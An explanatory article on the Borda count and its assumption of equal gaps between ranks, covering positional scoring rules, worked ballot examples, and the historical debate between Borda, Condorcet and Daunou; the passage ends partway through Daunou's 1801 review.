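# The Borda count and its assumption of equal gaps between ranks

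## Ranked ballots, point scales and pairwise counts

The Borda count is a voting rule for electing one winner from several candidates. Each voter ranks the candidates from best to worst. The last candidate on a ballot gets no points, the next one up gets one, the next gets two, and so on, and the candidate with the most points across all ballots wins. The rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda (1733–1799), a French mathematician and naval engineer who proposed it in 1770, although Nicholas of Cusa had described the same method in the fifteenth century. Slovenia uses it to fill two seats in its parliament, one for the Italian minority and one for the Hungarian. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) lists American college sports rankings and baseball awards among the rule's other uses.

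Under the Borda count, every step up a ballot is worth one point. People have argued for two and a half centuries about whether all steps should count equally.

### From ballots to points

A ranked ballot is one voter's ordering of all the candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives three conditions for this ordering: of any two different candidates, the voter places one above the other; if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C; and no candidate is above itself. A ballot therefore contains no ties, omissions or cycles. Three candidates allow six different ballots, and m candidates allow m × (m − 1) × … × 1, which is more than 3.6 million for ten candidates.

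The full set of ballots cast in an election is called its profile. Most voting rules ignore who cast which ballot, so a short table showing how many voters submitted each ranking can describe an election.

A positional scoring rule determines the result from the profile using a fixed list of points, one number for each place. A lower place can never earn more than a higher one, and first place must earn more than last. Each candidate receives the points for their place on each ballot, and the highest total wins. Plurality, the ordinary vote for a single favourite, uses the list 1, 0, …, 0. Antiplurality, or veto, uses 1, …, 1, 0, so each voter in effect votes against one candidate. With m candidates, the Borda count uses m − 1, m − 2, …, 1, 0, and a candidate's total is their Borda score. This score also equals the number of candidates ranked below them, added up over all ballots.

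Many organisations use other lists of points. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, gives the Eurovision Song Contest's list as 12, 10, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and then zero. He also treats the Formula 1 championship as an election in which each race is a voter that ranks the drivers. From 1961 to 1990, a win earned 9 points and second place 6. In 1991 the organisers raised the win to 10 and left the other places unchanged, and in 2003 they raised second place to 8. The gap between first and second place therefore grew from three points to four, then fell to two.

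### Why only the gaps matter

Suppose fourteen voters rank three candidates as follows.

| Ballots | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 1 | B | A | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. A scores 13 from six first places and one second place, C scores 14 from three first places and eight second places, and B wins with 15 from five of each.

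Adding two points to every place changes the list to 4, 3, 2. Each candidate appears exactly once on each of the fourteen ballots, so each gains 28 points. The totals become 41, 43 and 42, and B leads by the same margins as before. Halving the original points instead, to 1, ½ and 0, gives totals of 6½, 7½ and 7, and B still wins. Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2021), in *The Art and Beauty of Voting Power*, carry out the same two operations on an imaginary sports club with thirteen votes, and the result does not depend on the particular numbers.

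To prove this in general, let T(x) be candidate x's total and n the number of ballots. If every number w on the list becomes αw + β, candidate x's new total is αT(x) + nβ. The difference between candidates x and y is then α(T(x) − T(y)), because nβ cancels. As long as α is positive, whoever was ahead stays ahead. (A negative α would reverse the order, and an α of zero would make everybody tie.) Every positional scoring rule can therefore be written in infinitely many equivalent ways, as *Voting with Partial Orders* (2024) points out.

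The result is the same whether last place earns 0 points or 1, and whether each step is worth one point or fifty. Only the relative sizes of the gaps matter. The lists 2, 1, 0; 4, 3, 2; and 100, 50, 0 are the same rule because the two gaps in each are equal.

The proof requires complete ballots, which Borda assumed in his own scheme. Fox and Bruyns consider a race with five candidates in which a voter lists only three. One common method gives the listed candidates 5, 4 and 3 points and the other two nothing. If the scale started at 0 instead of 1, the listed candidates would get 4, 3 and 2, and the gap between the third candidate and the unlisted ones would shrink from three points to two, so adding a constant can change the result. Fox and Bruyns prefer a repair by the philosopher Michael Dummett, in which the unlisted candidates share the remaining points, here 1½ each on the 5-to-1 scale.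 Adding a constant then has no effect on the result, because the unlisted candidates gain it too.

### One number, three winners

Adding the same number to every place's points, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the result, so first place can always be set at 1 and last place at 0. With m candidates, that leaves m − 2 numbers to choose. With two candidates there are none to choose, and every positional scoring rule becomes a simple majority vote, so the size of the gaps matters only with three or more candidates. In this form, the Borda points for five candidates are 1, ¾, ½, ¼ and 0. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026), a paper on strategic voting, uses this form for any number of candidates.

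For three candidates a single number remains, the value of second place. Saari (1999), in *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes*, calls it s and lets it run from 0 to 1. Plurality is s = 0, antiplurality is s = 1, and the Borda count is s = ½. The totals for the fourteen ballots are then

- A = 6 + s
- B = 5 + 5s
- C = 3 + 8s

A's score starts highest but barely rises as s increases, because only one voter ranks A second. C's score starts lowest and rises fastest. B overtakes A at s = ¼, and C overtakes B at s = ⅔.

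| Value of s | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plurality) | 6 | 5 | 3 | A wins |
| ¼ | 6¼ | 6¼ | 5 | A and B tie |
| ½ (Borda) | 6½ | 7½ | 7 | B wins |
| ⅔ | 6⅔ | 8⅓ | 8⅓ | B and C tie |
| 1 (antiplurality) | 7 | 10 | 11 | C wins |

The same ballots can elect any of the three candidates, depending on the gap in points between first and second place, 1 − s, and the gap between second and third, s. A wins if the first gap is more than three times the second, and C wins if the second gap is more than twice the first. B wins between those limits.

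Scales near these cut-off points are used in real elections. The Pacific island state of Nauru elects its parliament by giving 1 point for a first place, ½ for a second, ⅓ for a third and so on. For three candidates, subtracting ⅓ from each number and multiplying by 3/2 turns this scale into 1, ¼, 0. On the fourteen ballots, A and B would tie under Nauru's scale.

The fourteen-ballot example shows that the choice of scale can matter, but not how often it does. Saari (2008), in *Mathematics and Voting*, gives a smaller example with eleven voters, in which each of the three candidates again wins under some scale. He also proves that one profile with three candidates can yield at most four different complete orders of finish, leaving ties aside, as the scale varies. The fourteen ballots reach that limit, since C passes A at s = 3/7. With ten candidates the limit is above three million.

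Saari reports a calculation he made with Maria Tataru for large three-candidate elections in which the voters are, on average, split evenly among the six possible orderings. The probability that some change of scale alters the order of finish in such an election is 0.69. This figure covers only close elections, and it counts a swap between second and third place as well as a change of winner. Profiles as sensitive as the fourteen ballots, which produce four orders with three ties between them as the scale changes, come up about 6% of the time.

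### Counting candidates two at a time

Pairwise counting uses the same ballots but no points, so its results don't depend on s. It compares two candidates at a time, ignoring the others, and the pairwise majority goes to the one that more voters rank above the other. Of the fourteen voters, eight rank B above A and six rank A above B, so B beats A. A and C tie at seven each, and so do B and C.

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate by a pairwise majority, and a Condorcet loser is one who loses to every other. Both terms are named after the Marquis de Condorcet (1743–1794), Borda's contemporary and critic. The fourteen ballots produce neither a Condorcet winner nor a Condorcet loser because of the ties. Even without ties, there may be no Condorcet winner, because pairwise majorities can form a cycle, as when X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X.

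The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with both a Condorcet winner and a Condorcet loser, using 21 voters and four candidates. Three voters rank the candidates ABCD, five ACBD, seven BDCA and six CBDA. C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. A is the Condorcet loser, losing to each of the others by 13 to 8, but has the most first places and would win under plurality. The Borda scores are 44 for B, 38 for C, 24 for A and 20 for D. So the Borda count does not elect A, but it elects B, who loses to C by one vote and whom all 21 voters rank above D.

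Unlike a pairwise count, the Borda count takes into account how far apart two candidates are on a ballot. A voter who ranks the candidates ACB and a voter who ranks them ABC each add one vote for A over B in a pairwise count. In Borda points, the first voter puts A two points ahead of B and the second only one. A candidate's Borda score nevertheless equals the sum of their votes in all the pairwise contests. A defender of the Borda count can argue that the extra place is evidence of a stronger preference, which a pairwise majority ignores. A critic can reply that it shows only that the voter ranked C between A and B.

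### What a ranking leaves out

This disagreement stems from a distinction between two kinds of information. Ordinal information is the order of a voter's preferences, such as A over B and B over C. Cardinal information is how strongly the voter prefers one candidate to another. Economists express strength of preference using utilities, numbers that represent how good each outcome is to the voter. Suppose one voter's utilities for A, B and C are 10, 9 and 0, and another's are 10, 1 and 0. Both voters submit the ballot ABC, even though the first would be nearly as happy with B as with A and the second sees little difference between B and C.

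Voters could report their utilities as numbers. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) gives a reason why elections so often use rankings instead: people may not know their utilities exactly, and a ranking is easier to provide.

If every voter's middle candidate stood the same fraction s of the way up from their worst candidate to their best, the totals 6 + s, 5 + 5s and 3 + 8s would measure the group's total satisfaction with each candidate, and the best scale would use that s. But the fraction can't be read from the fourteen ballots, and there is no reason why it should be the same for every voter. If each voter has their own, A's true total lies somewhere between 6 and 7, B's between 5 and 10, and C's between 3 and 11, and any of the three may be the candidate who would please the group most. These totals also assume that the distance from worst to best counts equally for every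 voter. Every positional scoring rule makes this separate assumption about fairness between people, whatever gaps it sets between ranks.

Borda's value of ½ is in the middle of the possible range, which makes it a somewhat appealing guess about voters, but other guesses are possible. Fox and Bruyns hold that the choice between a voter's top two candidates matters more than the choice between any later pair of neighbours, and they want the largest gap at the top. A scale for voters who mainly want to keep one candidate out of office would have its largest gap at the bottom. Armstrong and Mattei observe that each of the familiar scales rests on some idea of the correct score for each place. The political scientist William Riker, whom Saari quotes in order to disagree, concluded that "the choice of a positional voting method is subjective". According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Voting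 paradoxes*, mathematicians from Pierre-Simon Laplace onwards argued for two centuries over which scale is best. A ranking contains no information about how far apart its places are, so any justification for treating them as equally far apart has to come from somewhere else.

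## Borda's argument for equal gaps, 1770–1784

The German churchman Nicholas of Cusa proposed the same rule three and a half centuries before Borda's memoir appeared in print. While attending the Council of Basel in 1433–34, he described it as a way for the seven prince electors to choose the future Holy Roman Emperor. If there were ten candidates, each elector would receive ten slips of paper with one name on each. He would mark the least suitable candidate 1, the next 2, and so on up to 10 for the best. The electors would drop their slips into a sack, a priest would read them out, and the candidate with the highest total would win. Günter Hägele and Friedrich Pukelsheim, who translate the passage in a chapter of *The Church, the Councils, & Reform* (Christianson, Izbicki and Bellitto, 2008), find no sign that Borda took the method from Nicholas.

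Cusa recommended his rule because it took into account every comparison an elector could make among the candidates. Unlike Borda, he didn't explain why the numbers should rise in equal steps. McLean and London (1992), in *Ramon Lull and the Theory of Voting*, observe that he gave no mathematical or logical justification.

It is not certain when Borda first presented his argument for equal gaps. In a footnote to his memoir *On elections by ballot*, he states that he had presented its ideas to the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris on 16 June 1770. The Academy printed the memoir in its volume for 1781, which came out in 1784. The historian Éric Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents*, shows from the Academy's minutes that Borda read the memoir there on 21 July 1784. One week earlier Condorcet, the Academy's permanent secretary, had announced his own book on elections,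 and Brian takes Borda's reading as a claim to priority. Condorcet then added the memoir at the last minute to the volume in press, so 1781 is only that volume's nominal year. Borda's footnote is the only evidence for the 1770 presentation. No historian has found an earlier memoir or any archival trace of one, although Brian thinks it realistic that Borda spoke about elections around then, when the Academy was discussing its own reform.

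### Borda's 21 electors

Borda criticized plurality voting. He wrote that people generally believed the candidate with the most votes is the one the electors prefer. He agreed that this is true for two candidates, but set out to show that it can fail for three. In his example, 21 electors rank the candidates as follows.

| Ballots | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 7 | A | C | B |
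| 7 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

A has eight first places, B seven and C six, so A wins under plurality. Yet 13 of the 21 electors prefer B to A, and the same 13 prefer C to A. A is therefore the Condorcet loser, and wins only because B and C split the votes of those 13 electors. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust themselves against each other and then lose to a weaker third. He blamed the ballot, because an elector who writes down only B's name doesn't show whether he ranks C second or last.

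Borda's remedy was to have every elector rank all the candidates and to give 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third.

- A: 8 × 3 + 13 × 1 = 37
- B: 7 × 3 + 7 × 2 + 7 × 1 = 42
- C: 6 × 3 + 14 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 47

C wins and A comes last, the exact reverse of the plurality result.

This example is a good argument against plurality, but it gives little support to equal gaps. If last place is worth 0, second place s and first place 1, the totals are 8 for A, 7 + 7s for B and 6 + 14s for C. All three candidates tie at 8 when s is 1/7. At any higher value, C wins, B comes second and A comes last. Nauru's scale, where s is ¼, and antiplurality, where s is 1, would therefore give the same order as Borda's scale, so Borda needed a separate argument for choosing ½.

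### From "no reason" to equal steps

Borda's argument is about merit, by which he meant how good an elector judges a candidate to be. He took a single ballot, ABC, and reasoned roughly as follows.

1. The elector ranks B between A and C, so the merit he sees in B lies somewhere between the merits he sees in A and C.
2. It could lie anywhere in that range.
3. One therefore has "no reason to say" that the elector meant to place B nearer to A than to C, or nearer to C than to A.
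4. A's superiority over B must therefore count the same as B's superiority over C.
5. All electors are equal, so a given place must have the same value on every ballot, whoever filled it in and whichever candidate occupies it.

If a last place is worth a, and each step up adds b, the three places are worth a, a + b and a + 2b. For four candidates, Borda wrote only that the same reasoning gives a, a + b, a + 2b and a + 3b, without showing the steps. The second candidate lies between the first and the third, so the top two gaps are equal. The third lies between the second and the fourth, so the bottom two gaps are equal, and therefore all three are. The same argument extends to more candidates. Borda then set a and b to 1, since their values make no difference to the result.

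Step 4 makes an assumption about the distances within one ballot, while step 5 assumes that one elector's distances match another's. Suppose all 21 electors see equal gaps between ranks, but the eight who put A first feel more strongly, so that each of their gaps is k times as large as everybody else's. Measured from last place, the totals become 16k for A, 20 + k for B and 19 + 7k for C. When k is 1, C wins as before. Once k exceeds 19/9, a little over two, A wins. Equal gaps on each ballot are therefore not enough to justify Borda's totals as a measure of merit. The electors could also share a single scale with unequal gaps, in which case step 5 would hold and step 4 would fail.

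Step 5 is the easier of the two to defend if read as a principle of fairness. One can hold that all ballots should have equal influence without believing that all electors feel equally strongly. Borda's wording goes further, because it treats the same place on different ballots as the same degree of merit. In *Mathematical Derivation of an Election System*, the political scientist Alfred De Grazia (1953) calls the equality of all votes and opinions a fiction that Borda deliberately adopted as a postulate. He objects that a postulate is harder to justify when it must serve both a scientific and a social purpose. Borda's postulate leaves out real differences between voters, which is a shortcoming in science but may be right in a rule for sharing out power.

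Fairness between electors does not support step 4, however, because every positional scoring rule treats electors equally, whatever its gaps. The case for equal gaps therefore depends on the argument that there is no reason to suppose the gaps are unequal.

### Unknown is not halfway

Borda's argument doesn't establish that the gaps are equal. He was right that the ballot ABC doesn't show whether B is nearer to A or to C, but that gives no more reason to place B exactly halfway than to place it nearer to one end. De Grazia accepts Borda's premise but rejects his conclusion, because "this negative statement does not justify its opposite".

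Whether C beats A among the 21 electors depends on the assumption of equal gaps. If each elector's favourite scores 1 and last choice scores 0, A's total merit is exactly 8, but C's may lie anywhere between 6 and 20, because fourteen electors rank C second. If those fourteen all placed C only a tenth of the way up from their last choice to their first, C's total would be 7.4, which is less than A's.

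Another difficulty is that "halfway" depends on what one measures. Suppose three square fields are ranked by size, the largest with sides of 30 metres and the smallest with sides of 10. If there is no reason to place the middle field nearer to either, Borda's argument gives it sides of 20 metres, and so an area of 400 square metres. But the outer two fields have areas of 900 and 100 square metres, and the same argument applied to areas gives the middle field 500. Ignorance can't justify both answers, so one must first decide which quantity the elector is judging, and merit has no natural scale.

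Adding a candidate can also change the relative gaps between the others. On the ballot ABC, Borda's points put B halfway up from C to A. If a fourth candidate, D, enters and this elector ranks them ADBC, B is only a third of the way up, even though the elector's opinion of A, B and C hasn't changed. De Grazia lists a version of this among the scheme's defects, noting that a first place is worth less relative to a second when there are more candidates. A defender could answer that D's position is evidence of a larger gap between A and B, because D is more likely to fall between them if they are far apart. This is plausible, but it depends on how candidates tend to be spread out, and Borda made no claim about that.

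Borda's argument can be partly saved by treating ½ as an estimate. If B is as likely to lie a given distance above the midpoint as the same distance below it, ½ is the right value on average, though it may be wrong for almost every elector. Laplace later rebuilt Borda's case on explicit probabilities. Even then, the errors cancel out over many ballots only if they aren't all in the same direction. Electors who know the same candidates may well share an opinion of them, as the fourteen did of the mediocre C.

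A more cautious defence of ½ doesn't rely on probabilities. If B's true position may be anywhere from 0 to 1, a guess of ½ is never wrong by more than ½, while any other guess can be. Plurality in effect sets B at 0, which may be wrong by the whole distance between best and worst. De Grazia admits that plurality is open to the same complaint as Borda's points. So a critic who rejects equal gaps for lack of evidence can't treat plurality as the neutral choice. De Grazia suggests that evidence of how intensely electors feel could have supplied the weights instead.

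### The same scores without any merit

Borda's memoir also contains a second voting method, and it supports equal gaps much better than his argument about merit does. Instead of ranking the candidates, the electors hold a separate election for every pair of them. Each candidate's score is the number of votes they receive in all their contests together. For the 21 electors the results are

- A against B: 8 to 13
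- A against C: 8 to 13
- B against C: 8 to 13

A collects 8 + 8 = 16 votes, B collects 13 + 8 = 21 and C collects 13 + 13 = 26. The candidates finish in the same order as before, with the same margins of five. Barnett points out in *The French Connection* (2020) that adding the number of electors, 21, to each total gives the earlier totals of 37, 42 and 47. The totals differ by 21 because Borda gave one point for a last place. If last place earns nothing, the Borda scores are 16, 21 and 26.

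Borda proved for three candidates that a candidate's points equal their total votes in the paired contests plus a constant. Let a candidate have y first places, x second places and z third places, so there are E = y + x + z electors. The candidate's points are 3y + 2x + z, which equals 2y + x + E. In the paired contests, each first place gives the candidate two votes, each second place gives one and each third place gives none, for a total of 2y + x. The two totals differ by E, which is the same for every candidate.

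The general proof hardly needs algebra. Candidate X's Borda score is the number of times, over all ballots, that a voter ranks X above some rival. One can count these instances ballot by ballot, which gives the Borda points, or rival by rival, which gives X's votes in each paired contest. The total has to be the same. In symbols, if N(X, Y) is the number of voters who rank X above Y, then

Borda score of X = the sum of N(X, Y) over all rivals Y.

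This holds for any number of candidates and voters, as long as the ballots are complete.

It follows that the Borda count can never elect a Condorcet loser, and so avoids the fault Borda had found in plurality. With n voters and m candidates, n votes are cast in each pairwise contest, and the average Borda score is n(m − 1)/2. A Condorcet loser gets fewer than half the votes in each of its m − 1 contests, so it always scores below the average and some other candidate must score above it. In Borda's example the average is 21, and A scores 16.

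With three candidates, scores can be calculated from pairwise votes alone only if the gaps between ranks are equal. Suppose two voters cast the ballots ABC and CBA in one election, and two voters cast BAC and CAB in another. Every pairwise contest in both elections is tied at one vote each. If first place is worth 1 point, second place s and last place 0, B scores 2s in the first election and 1 in the second. These totals match only if s is ½, which puts second place exactly halfway between first and last.

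Borda thought that his second method, paired elections, would be impractical with many candidates (ten would need 45 elections), and he recommended the ranked ballot because it was quicker. He never explained why he described the second method. Barnett suggests that he may have hoped to win over sceptics, since nobody disputes that the candidate with more votes should win a contest between two. Comparing candidates in pairs was an older idea. The Catalan writer Ramon Llull had nuns elect an abbess this way in his thirteenth-century novel *Blanquerna*. McLean and London interpret Llull's instructions as adding up the votes from all the comparisons, which would make his procedure identical to Borda's second method, but they concede that he may have meant counting the comparisons each candidate won.

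De Grazia doubts that the two methods would agree in practice. Separate elections leave time for campaigns and deals between them, so people might not vote as their rankings would predict. This is a fair concern about real elections, but it does not affect the proof, which compares two ways of counting the same ballots.

### Two readings of one point

The identity gives equal gaps a second meaning. Borda first reasoned that the ballot ABC gives A two points more than C because the elector sees two units more merit in A. But A's two points can also be read as one for each candidate ranked below A. *Telescope Time Without Tears* (2009), a proposal for allocating observing time to astronomers, explains the Borda count this way. The voter mentally holds every paired contest, and A wins two of them, B one and C none. Moving up one place on a ballot always means passing one more rival, so every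 step is worth one point. Each pairwise preference counts once, and this reading requires no assumption about how strong the preference is.

De Grazia's objection to step 4 does not apply to this reading, because B no longer has to lie halfway between A and C. The assumption about equal electors is also weaker, since it requires only that each voter have one vote in each contest.

Adding the pairwise contests together still needs justification. A's lead over B in Borda scores is A's margin in the contest between them plus the difference between A's and B's total votes against all the other candidates. Voters' preferences about a third candidate, C, can therefore decide whether A or B finishes ahead.

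In his closing calculation, Borda asked how many first places a candidate needs under plurality to be certain of winning under his method too. In the worst case for candidate A, everyone who doesn't put A first puts A last, and a single rival B takes all the other first places and is second on all of A's ballots. With m candidates, A then needs more than (m − 1)/m of the votes, which is two-thirds for three candidates and three-quarters for four. When there are at least as many candidates as electors, A needs a unanimous vote, and Borda remarked that this might justify the custom of a northern nation, by which he meant Poland, in electing its king. These thresholds depend on the equal gaps. With three candidates, if a first place is worth 1, a second place s and a last place 0, A needs more than 1/(2 − s) of the votes, which is only half when s is 0.

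Suppose that 13 of 21 electors vote ABC and the other eight vote BCA. A has 62% of the first places, short of two-thirds. The Borda scores are 26 for A, 29 for B and 8 for C, so B wins. If C were not a candidate, A would beat B by 13 to 8, a lead of five votes. But all 21 electors prefer B to C, while only 13 prefer A to C, so the comparisons with C give B eight more points than A and B finishes three points ahead.

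Borda accepted such results because he held that a candidate's claim to be elected rests on every position the electors give them, and that a good election must compare each candidate with every competitor. On that view, the electors' unanimous preference for B over C counts in B's favor. That preference is irrelevant to someone who wants to know only whether the electors prefer A or B. A also beats both rivals one to one in this example, and in 1785 Condorcet criticized Borda's method because such a candidate can lose under it.

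## Condorcet's and Daunou's objections, 1785–1803

When 13 electors vote ABC and eight vote BCA, A beats both rivals head to head but loses under the Borda count. If first place is worth 1, second place s and last place 0, A scores 13 and B scores 8 + 13s, so A wins whenever s is below 5/13. On those ballots, the Borda count's only fault would be that it values second place too highly. Condorcet's example of 1785 is a stronger objection, because its Condorcet winner loses under every scale that puts first place above second.

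Condorcet at first praised Borda's criticism of plurality voting. In the summary he wrote as the Academy's secretary to accompany Borda's *Mémoire sur les Élections au Scrutin* in 1784, he called Borda's observations on this usual method of election "very important and absolutely new". Elsewhere, Brian reports, Condorcet dismissed Borda's approach as "physicaille", a mocking word for physics. Borda had treated votes as quantities to add up, without asking how likely the voters were to be right.

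In 1785 Condorcet published his *Essay on the Application of Analysis to the Probability of Decisions Rendered by a Plurality of Votes*. He had added a few paragraphs to its long preface about a method proposed by "a celebrated Geometer", whom he did not name. He described the method more broadly than Borda had, giving a first place the value one, a second place less, and a third place less again, without requiring equal steps. In Barnett's translation, Condorcet grants that the method is very simple and that a well-chosen "law of decreases" can avoid many of plurality's errors. He denied that the method was fully protected against these errors.

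### The 81 voters

In Condorcet's example, 81 voters rank three candidates as follows.

| Ballots | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | B | C |
| 1 | A | C | B |
| 10 | C | A | B |
| 29 | B | A | C |
| 10 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | B | A |

A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. B beats C by 69 to 12. Each candidate's Borda score is the sum of their votes in these contests.

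- A: 41 + 60 = 101
- B: 40 + 69 = 109
- C: 21 + 12 = 33

B wins by eight points. To find out whether another scale would elect A, one can count how often each candidate holds each place.

| Candidate | First places | Second places | Third places |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 39 | 11 |
| B | 39 | 31 | 11 |
| C | 11 | 11 | 59 |

A and B have the same number of third places. On the other 70 ballots B has eight more first places than A, and A has eight more second places than B. If first place is worth 1, second place s and third place 0, A scores 31 + 39s and B scores 39 + 31s. B's lead is therefore

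(39 + 31s) − (31 + 39s) = 8(1 − s).

B leads A for every s below 1, and they tie at 70 when s = 1 (antiplurality). C's total, 11 + 11s, is always far lower. So B wins under every scale that gives more points for first place than for second, and A is not the sole winner under any scale.

The same problem arises with more than three candidates. Suppose all 81 voters rank several additional candidates below A, B and C. A and B still have eleven third places each, so B leads A by eight times the gap between first and second place, regardless of the other gaps. So no positional scoring rule for three or more candidates can always elect the Condorcet winner. Making Borda's gaps unequal would change which elections go wrong, but it could not prevent every failure.

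A positional scoring rule uses only the table of places, and different ballots can produce the same table. With 29 ballots ABC, two ACB, nine CAB, 30 BAC, nine BCA and two CBA, every candidate has the same number of first, second and third places as in Condorcet's example, so every positional scoring rule gives the same totals. But B now beats A by 41 to 40 and is the Condorcet winner. A's votes against B can be any whole number from 31 to 42 without altering the table, and A has a majority only at 41 and 42. Someone who had only the table would do well to guess that a majority preferred B to A, but Condorcet had the ballots, and on those a majority preferred A.

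### Judgements that should not count

Condorcet argued that plurality goes wrong by leaving out judgements that ought to count, while Borda's method goes wrong by including judgements that ought not to. Borda's method counts the lower preferences that plurality ignores, but lets them affect the result between candidates whom they don't concern. Condorcet's French sentence on the two errors appears in *La pensée politique francophone*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Fribourg.

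In the 81-voter election, the judgements that don't concern the choice between A and B are those about C. A beats B by one vote. C loses heavily to both, but B receives 69 votes against C and A receives only 60, so B gains nine more points than A from these comparisons and finishes eight points ahead.

Forty voters rank A immediately above B, and 30 rank B immediately above A, which puts A ten points ahead. On the other eleven ballots C stands between the two, and because the gaps between ranks are equal, the preference between A and B is worth two points instead of one. Ten of these voters prefer B and one prefers A, which gives B a net 18 points. Each of the ten BCA voters therefore has twice as much influence on the comparison between A and B as each of the 30 ABC voters.

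A defender of Borda can again take C's position as evidence of a stronger preference. Condorcet would answer that each voter can give only one of two replies to the question of whether A or B should win. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow turned a related demand into a formal condition on voting rules. Saari later used the same 81 ballots to defend Borda.

Condorcet's example is weak by the standard of his own theory, which treats votes as fallible judgements about which candidate is really better. On that view, 41 votes to 40 are hardly any evidence that A is better than B. If one voter switched from A to B, B would be the Condorcet winner. B also gets nine more votes against C than A does. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, points out that, contrary to Condorcet's argument, the majority's candidate isn't always the one most likely to be best, and that Borda's rule sometimes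 gives a sharper estimate. The 81 ballots prove that Borda's method can overrule a majority. Whether it is wrong to do so depends on whether an election is meant to carry out the majority's wish or to find the best candidate, and Condorcet hoped that one method would do both.

### Majorities in a circle

Condorcet wanted to keep Borda's ranked ballots but discard the points. He broke each ballot into propositions such as "A is better than B". If voters are right more often than wrong, the side with more votes is more likely to be correct, and a larger majority is stronger evidence. Borda's second method added up each candidate's votes from all the pairs, whereas Condorcet decided each pair separately and elected the candidate who beat every other.

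His first illustration has 60 voters, of whom 23 vote ACB, 19 BCA, 16 CBA and 2 CAB. C has 18 first places, the fewest of the three, but beats A by 37 to 23 and B by 41 to 19. Plurality elects A. The Borda count elects C, with 78 points against 54 for B and 48 for A, so this example is an argument against plurality but not against the Borda count.

Condorcet then kept the same first places and changed the rest of the ballots.

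| Ballots | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | A | B | C |
| 17 | B | C | A |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 10 | C | A | B |
| 8 | C | B | A |

Now A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. Every voter has a consistent ranking, but the majorities form a cycle. This is now called Condorcet's paradox. Whichever candidate wins, more than half of the voters would have preferred one particular rival. Borda's method never produces a cycle because it compares point totals, and if A's total is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's must be higher than C's.

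With more candidates, majorities can contradict each other in more ways. Three candidates form three pairs, each with two possible results, which makes eight combinations. Six of these match a ranking and two are cycles. With four candidates, only 24 of the 64 combinations match a ranking, and with five, only 120 of 1,024 do. These figures show why Condorcet needed a general procedure, although they don't give the probability of a cycle, since voters don't produce the combinations at random.

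Condorcet took a cycle as a sign that the voters' opinions were uncertain, and he identified two situations in which none can occur. In the first, a candidate has more than half of the first places and therefore beats everyone. In the second, every majority is required to be large. With three candidates, one ballot can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle, so among n voters those majorities contain at most 2n votes in total. In the 60-voter cycle they contain 33 + 42 + 35 = 110 out of a possible 120. The three majorities can't all exceed two-thirds of the voters, so requiring a margin of more than a third of the votes rules out a cycle, but it may also leave the assembly with no decision.

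### Dropping the weakest majorities

Condorcet advised assemblies that had to elect someone to disregard the smallest majorities. Barnett translates two versions of this advice. In the preface, Condorcet tells the assembly to accept majorities in order of size, starting with the largest, and to stop as soon as they produce a result. In the main text, he tells it to start with all the majorities and, if they contradict each other, to delete those with "the least plurality" one after another and follow the opinion that remains.

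Both versions elect B in the 60-voter example. The smallest majority is A's 33 to 27 over B. Dropping it leaves B beating C and C beating A, so B ranks first. B also has the highest Borda score, with 69 against 58 for A and 53 for C, even though A beats B head to head and would win under plurality.

With four candidates the instructions become unclear. Suppose that six of fifteen voters rank A, B and C in the order ABC, five in the order BCA and four in the order CAB. Eight of the fifteen put a fourth candidate, D, in last place, and the other seven put D first. The majorities, from largest to smallest, are

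- B over C, 11 to 4
- A over B, 10 to 5
- C over A, 9 to 6
- A, B and C each over D, 8 to 7

A, B and C form a cycle, and D is the Condorcet loser. If one deletes the smallest majorities first, D's three defeats all disappear before the cycle is broken. Deleting C's majority over A then breaks the cycle. The remaining majorities rank A above B and B above C, but don't rank D. A and D have no remaining defeats, and Condorcet's text doesn't settle which of them wins, although D originally lost every contest.

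A sensible repair is to accept the majorities in order from largest to smallest, skipping only those that contradict the ones already accepted. This skips C's majority over A and keeps the three over D, which gives the order ABCD and elects A. But Condorcet never told his readers to skip a majority and carry on, and he gave no example with four candidates that would show what he meant. The nineteenth-century mathematician Isaac Todhunter, whom Barnett quotes, found the book's obscurity and self-contradiction "without any parallel" in his experience of mathematical works. Young reads Condorcet more generously, reconstructing the procedure as a statistically correct way to find the most likely ranking, but he has to supply a meaning that Condorcet's words leave open.

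Condorcet's theoretical method was so complex that nobody ever proposed using it, according to *Condorcet's Theoretical Method*, from a nineteenth-century pamphlet in Sir Robert Stout's collection. Condorcet left it out of the constitution he drafted for France in 1792. The following year he proposed a simpler method, which Geneva seems to have used for some time, according to *Condorcet's Practical Method* in the same collection. The simpler method counts first places and elects any candidate with an absolute majority. If there is none, it moves to a second count.

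### The Institute's experiment

In 1795 the new National Institute, which had replaced the royal academies, adopted Borda's method for electing members on the recommendation of the historian and statesman Pierre Daunou (1761–1840). Napoleon Bonaparte became a member while the method was in force, and in March 1800, during a brief term as the Institute's president, he asked for a review of the voting system. Barnett notes that this seems to have been his only intervention in how the Institute was run. Daunou carried out the review.

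Daunou presented his report in July 1801 and published it in 1803, after both Condorcet and Borda had died. The report contradicted his own earlier advice. He restated Condorcet's criticisms and then argued that Borda's memoir rested on "inaccurate, incomplete observations, which lead to very false results".

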